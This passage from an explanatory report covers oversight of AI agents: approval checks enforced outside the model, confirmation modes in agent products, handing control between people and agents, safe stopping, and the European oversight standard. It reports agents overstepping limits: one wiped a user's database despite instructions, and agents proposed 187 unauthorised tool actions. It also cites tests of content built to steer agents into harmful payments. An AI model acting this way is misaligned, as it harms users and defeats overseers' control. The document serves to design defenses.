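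Neither method is enough by itself, because circumstances can change while the payment stays the same. If a colleague paid the printer by phone at 10:30, sending the preserved £4,800 order would pay the printer twice. Before sending, the software should also check that the invoice is still unpaid, that the supplier's account number matches the frozen record, and that the manager still has the authority she had when she approved the payment.

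Irshad and colleagues tested their design on 24 scenarios, most of which included content meant to steer the agent into a harmful action or mislead the person approving it. Between 68% and 100% of the harmful attempts succeeded without the design, depending on the model, and none succeeded with it. The agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks, and the design never wrongly blocked one. In these tests, the confirmation displayed the true action and the software ran nothing else. But a program played the approver, so the tests didn't measure how often a tired manager would notice an extra zero.

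### Why the rule has to be outside the model

Instructing the agent to ask before it pays more than a certain amount is simpler but less reliable, because the instruction is only one piece of the text the model is processing. Jason Lemkin's agent wiped his database despite being instructed not to.

Training a model to ask for confirmation works better than telling it to, but is still imperfect. OpenAI trained Operator, its browser agent, to request confirmation before risky actions. Operator's system card of January 2025 reported that it did so 92% of the time across 607 test tasks. At that rate, an agent that took 200 such actions a month would take about 16 of them without asking. By contrast, ordinary code that compares £4,800 with a limit gives the same answer every time.

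*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) puts such code in a layer between the agents and their tools. The layer can allow each proposed action, block it, change it before allowing it (for example, by removing personal data), or pause it for a person. This works only if every relevant action has to pass through the layer, so in the accounts department the layer, not the agent, should hold the bank credentials. An agent may ask for more permissions, but a separate fixed check compares the request with the written limits, and changing those limits requires approval from outside the system.

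In one test, the researchers set their prototype to show every agent all the available tools without giving it any more authority. Over 25 runs of each of three sample applications, the agents proposed 56, 45 and 86 actions that they had no authority to take, and the layer stopped all of them. The researchers caution that these counts are not a security evaluation, but the agents did try to use tools merely because the tools were visible. A system that relied on instructions instead of the layer would have needed those instructions to prevent all 187 attempts.

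A fixed rule can only test what can be defined precisely. It can compare two amounts, but it cannot reliably tell whether an email promises a customer a refund. The layer may need another AI model to judge that, and Luo and Leon-Garcia regard this kind of enforcement as probabilistic. It therefore still makes sense to tell the agent to ask when it is unsure, as long as this instruction can only add requests, so that an agent that is sure about £48,000 should still have to wait.

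Moving this rule out of the model is part of a wider trend in how developers build agents. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changing the software around a model rather than the model itself.

### How current products ask

Products and toolkits differ in what triggers a request and how the person can respond. The comparison below draws on *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) and, for Claude Code's modes, on Huang and Zhou.

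| Product or toolkit | How it decides whether to ask | What people can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The user's rules on what to ask about, allow or deny | One of five modes, from asking about anything dangerous to never asking |
| GitHub Copilot's command-line tool | Lists of allowed and denied tools | Which tools go on each list |
| LangChain, a toolkit for building agents | Which tool the agent wants to use | Approve, edit or reject |
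| Cursor, a programming tool | An administrator's settings | Allow, warn, require a further check, or deny |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Optionally, whether the agent's confidence falls below a threshold | The threshold |

LangChain's edit option is useful for payments because a manager can correct a wrong amount without making the agent start over. But a trigger that depends only on the tool treats a £5 payment and a £50,000 payment alike, so a company would have to add its own rule about amounts. The confidence threshold saves the manager from many needless requests, but it would miss the £48,000 error if the agent was confident that it had read the invoice correctly.

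The published test figures measure different parts of the process. OpenAI's 92% is how often the agent asked, while the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment is how often a person refused a dangerous command. If one product had both rates, it would stop about one dangerous action in eight. Even if the agent always asked, that would rise only to 13.6%, so most of the possible improvement is in what happens after the agent asks.

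Luo and Leon-Garcia know of no widely adopted standard for how a system should pause, what it should show the reviewer and how it should record the answer. A company that uses agents from three suppliers may therefore have three kinds of request, each with its own buttons and log.

### Taking over a live session

The manager might take over at invoice 75 because the printer disputes the amount and she wants to settle it by phone. Once it is settled, she can hand the session back to the agent.

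The agent has to stop before the person taking over starts. If both can act in the accounting system, she may correct a supplier's record while the agent overwrites it from an older copy. The system should give control to one of them at a time and show which one has it.

She also needs to know where things stand, and a log of 600 actions won't tell her quickly enough. A usable summary would fit on one screen:

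- what the agent has finished, and what it has started but not confirmed;
- what it was about to do, and why;
- what it is unsure of, such as whether two invoices are duplicates;
- which steps she can still reverse, and by when;
- any deadline, such as the bank's cut-off time.

The software should compile the factual items from its own records, for the same reason that the payment request should come from the payment order. If an agent wrongly treats invoice 60 as paid, its summary will repeat the error.

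Handing control back is just as easy to get wrong. When OpenAI launched Operator, users could take control of the browser to type passwords or card details, and OpenAI said that the agent did not record what they entered. This is good for privacy, but an agent without a record of the takeover may be working from an outdated plan. After the manager has paid the printer £4,500 by phone, the agent's plan still includes £4,800 for invoice 75. The agent should check the accounts again and make a new plan before it continues. Approvals she gave before the takeover should lapse unless this check shows that nothing relevant has changed. She should also be able to hand back only part of the work, for example every invoice except the printer's.

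### How long a driver needs

Researchers have measured takeover times most thoroughly in cars. UN Regulation 157 sets requirements for automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car while the person behind the wheel does something else. The first version allowed this only in one lane at up to 60 km/h, and a later one allows lane changes and speeds up to 130 km/h, according to *ALKS*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW.

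While the system is active, the car must handle every situation, including failures, and the driver can override it at any time. A copy of the regulation on MarkLines, a car industry data service, describes the handover. When the system asks the driver to take over, the car suspends any on-board display he is using for something else. If he doesn't respond appropriately, the car must be able to come to a stop. Unless there is a severe failure, it must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins stopping, and it keeps driving itself during that time. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds.

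Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take the wheel. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 analysis of 129 studies found an average takeover time of a little under three seconds, but many of those studies staged an emergency, which makes people hurry. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked drivers in a simulator to take over without any urgency, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The slowest driver would have far exceeded a ten-second limit, so the car needs a way to stop safely without the driver.

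In a 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after taking the wheel before their steering was stable again. Those drivers could see the road as soon as they looked up, and they had probably driven for years. A manager who takes over from an agent at invoice 75 will probably need minutes, because she can't see what it did with the previous 74 just by looking at the screen.

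A person taking over from office software usually has the time she needs, because an unpaid invoice can wait until the afternoon, whereas a car at 130 km/h can't wait for its driver. Designers should therefore avoid countdowns in office software unless waiting is dangerous, as when a trading system is sending out wrong orders. In that case the system needs its own way to stop safely, like a car's stopping manoeuvre, because the person may respond too late or not at all.

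### Stopping with half the steps done

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to let people bring a high-risk system to a stop in a safe state. For a car, that is roughly a standstill, although stopping on a motorway is not very safe. Halting software immediately can leave its work half-finished.

Suppose an agent is moving a business to a new cleaning company. It has to (1) create a record for the new supplier, (2) place an order, (3) pay a £2,000 deposit, (4) agree a start date and (5) cancel the old contract. If someone stops the agent after step 3, the business has paid a deposit but has no start date. It still has its old cleaners, because the agent was going to cancel their contract last. If the agent had cancelled that contract first, stopping it at the same point would have left the business without cleaners.

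Software engineers handle this with the saga pattern, which Huang and Zhou apply to agents. Each step has another that compensates for it, and if the task fails, the system performs the compensating steps in reverse order. Here it would request a refund of the deposit, cancel the order and then delete the supplier's record. These steps may not fully undo the task, since the supplier may keep the deposit. So the approval point belongs just before step 3, the first step that the company can't reverse on its own.

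A stop button could therefore offer a choice between halting everything at once and letting the current step finish. Halting at once is right if the agent is paying the wrong people, but letting the step finish is better if it is halfway through copying a database, because half a copy may be unusable. Either way, the system should then list each step as done, not started or uncertain, and stay stopped until a person restarts it.

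Something also has to detect that a stop is necessary. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tests a supervisory layer for robots, separate from the agent that controls them. Over 1,000 simulated trials, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and other methods that checked actions before they began did equally well. But when conditions changed after the robot had started, it always continued unsafely without the layer, compared with 22.2% of cases with it. With the layer, the robot also recovered successfully 90.7% of the time.

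These results come from a simulation, and a real robot might do worse. They still suggest that a check at the start can't replace monitoring during the action, and that monitoring misses a lot. If a robot sets off carrying a box towards an empty spot, even a perfect approval doesn't protect a person who walks there a few seconds later.

### Several agents and one person

A task may pass between several agents before it reaches a person. Suppose a coordinating agent asks one agent to check the invoices and another to prepare the payments. When the payments agent requests approval for £4,800, the manager needs to know where the amount came from. The log should link the request to the original instruction and to the agent that read the invoice, so that she can see the steps that led to the payment before she approves it.

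An agent that delegates work also shouldn't pass on all its powers. Luo and Leon-Garcia would give each agent its own identity and only the permissions its part of the task requires. The agent that checks invoices needs permission to read them but not to pay anyone. In their sample configuration, the coordinator may create up to three helpers, helpers may delegate further only down to a second level, and the whole task must end after 180 seconds or $1 of computing costs. Any agent must wait for approval before saving a note.

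If the manager lets the payments agent pay the printer, another agent shouldn't be able to use that approval, even for the same invoice, or the printer may get paid twice. A stop also has to reach every agent the coordinator started, including any that those agents created. Otherwise the coordinator halts while the others keep sending payments.

More agents can also mean more interruptions. The prototype's supply-chain application paused for approval an average of 9.3 times per run, and its research assistant 1.3 times. Luo and Leon-Garcia used a script to approve every request, so their runs finished without delay. A person supervising 20 supply-chain runs a day would receive about 186 requests and, at one minute each, would need about three hours to answer them.

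### The European standard on human oversight

A technical standard may eventually give EU providers detailed instructions for much of this. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing one on human oversight as Part 3 of their framework for trustworthy AI. In December 2025, AESIA still listed human oversight under Part 1, together with logging and transparency. By May 2026, Part 1 covered only logging, according to the draft's title in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

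The draft of Part 3 came out on 7 August 2026, and the public could comment until 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page from the German standards body DIN. National standards bodies usually vote on a European draft twice. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that, because the AI standards were late, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that they could publish these standards without the second vote if the first was positive. This saves time, but national bodies lose their last chance to reject the text after it has been revised in response to comments.

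Companies will not have to follow the standard, but if the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators will presume that a system that meets it also meets the parts of the AI Act it covers. Until then, each provider has to decide for itself what counts as an effective stop button or a comprehensible summary. An international document, ISO/IEC 42105, is also in preparation. According to DIN's *Information technology* (2025), its draft was open for comment until February 2026. Its title describes it as guidance, whereas the European draft also contains requirements.

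According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page on the same draft by the British standards body BSI, Part 3 is mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It may therefore help a software company design the screen where a manager approves payments.
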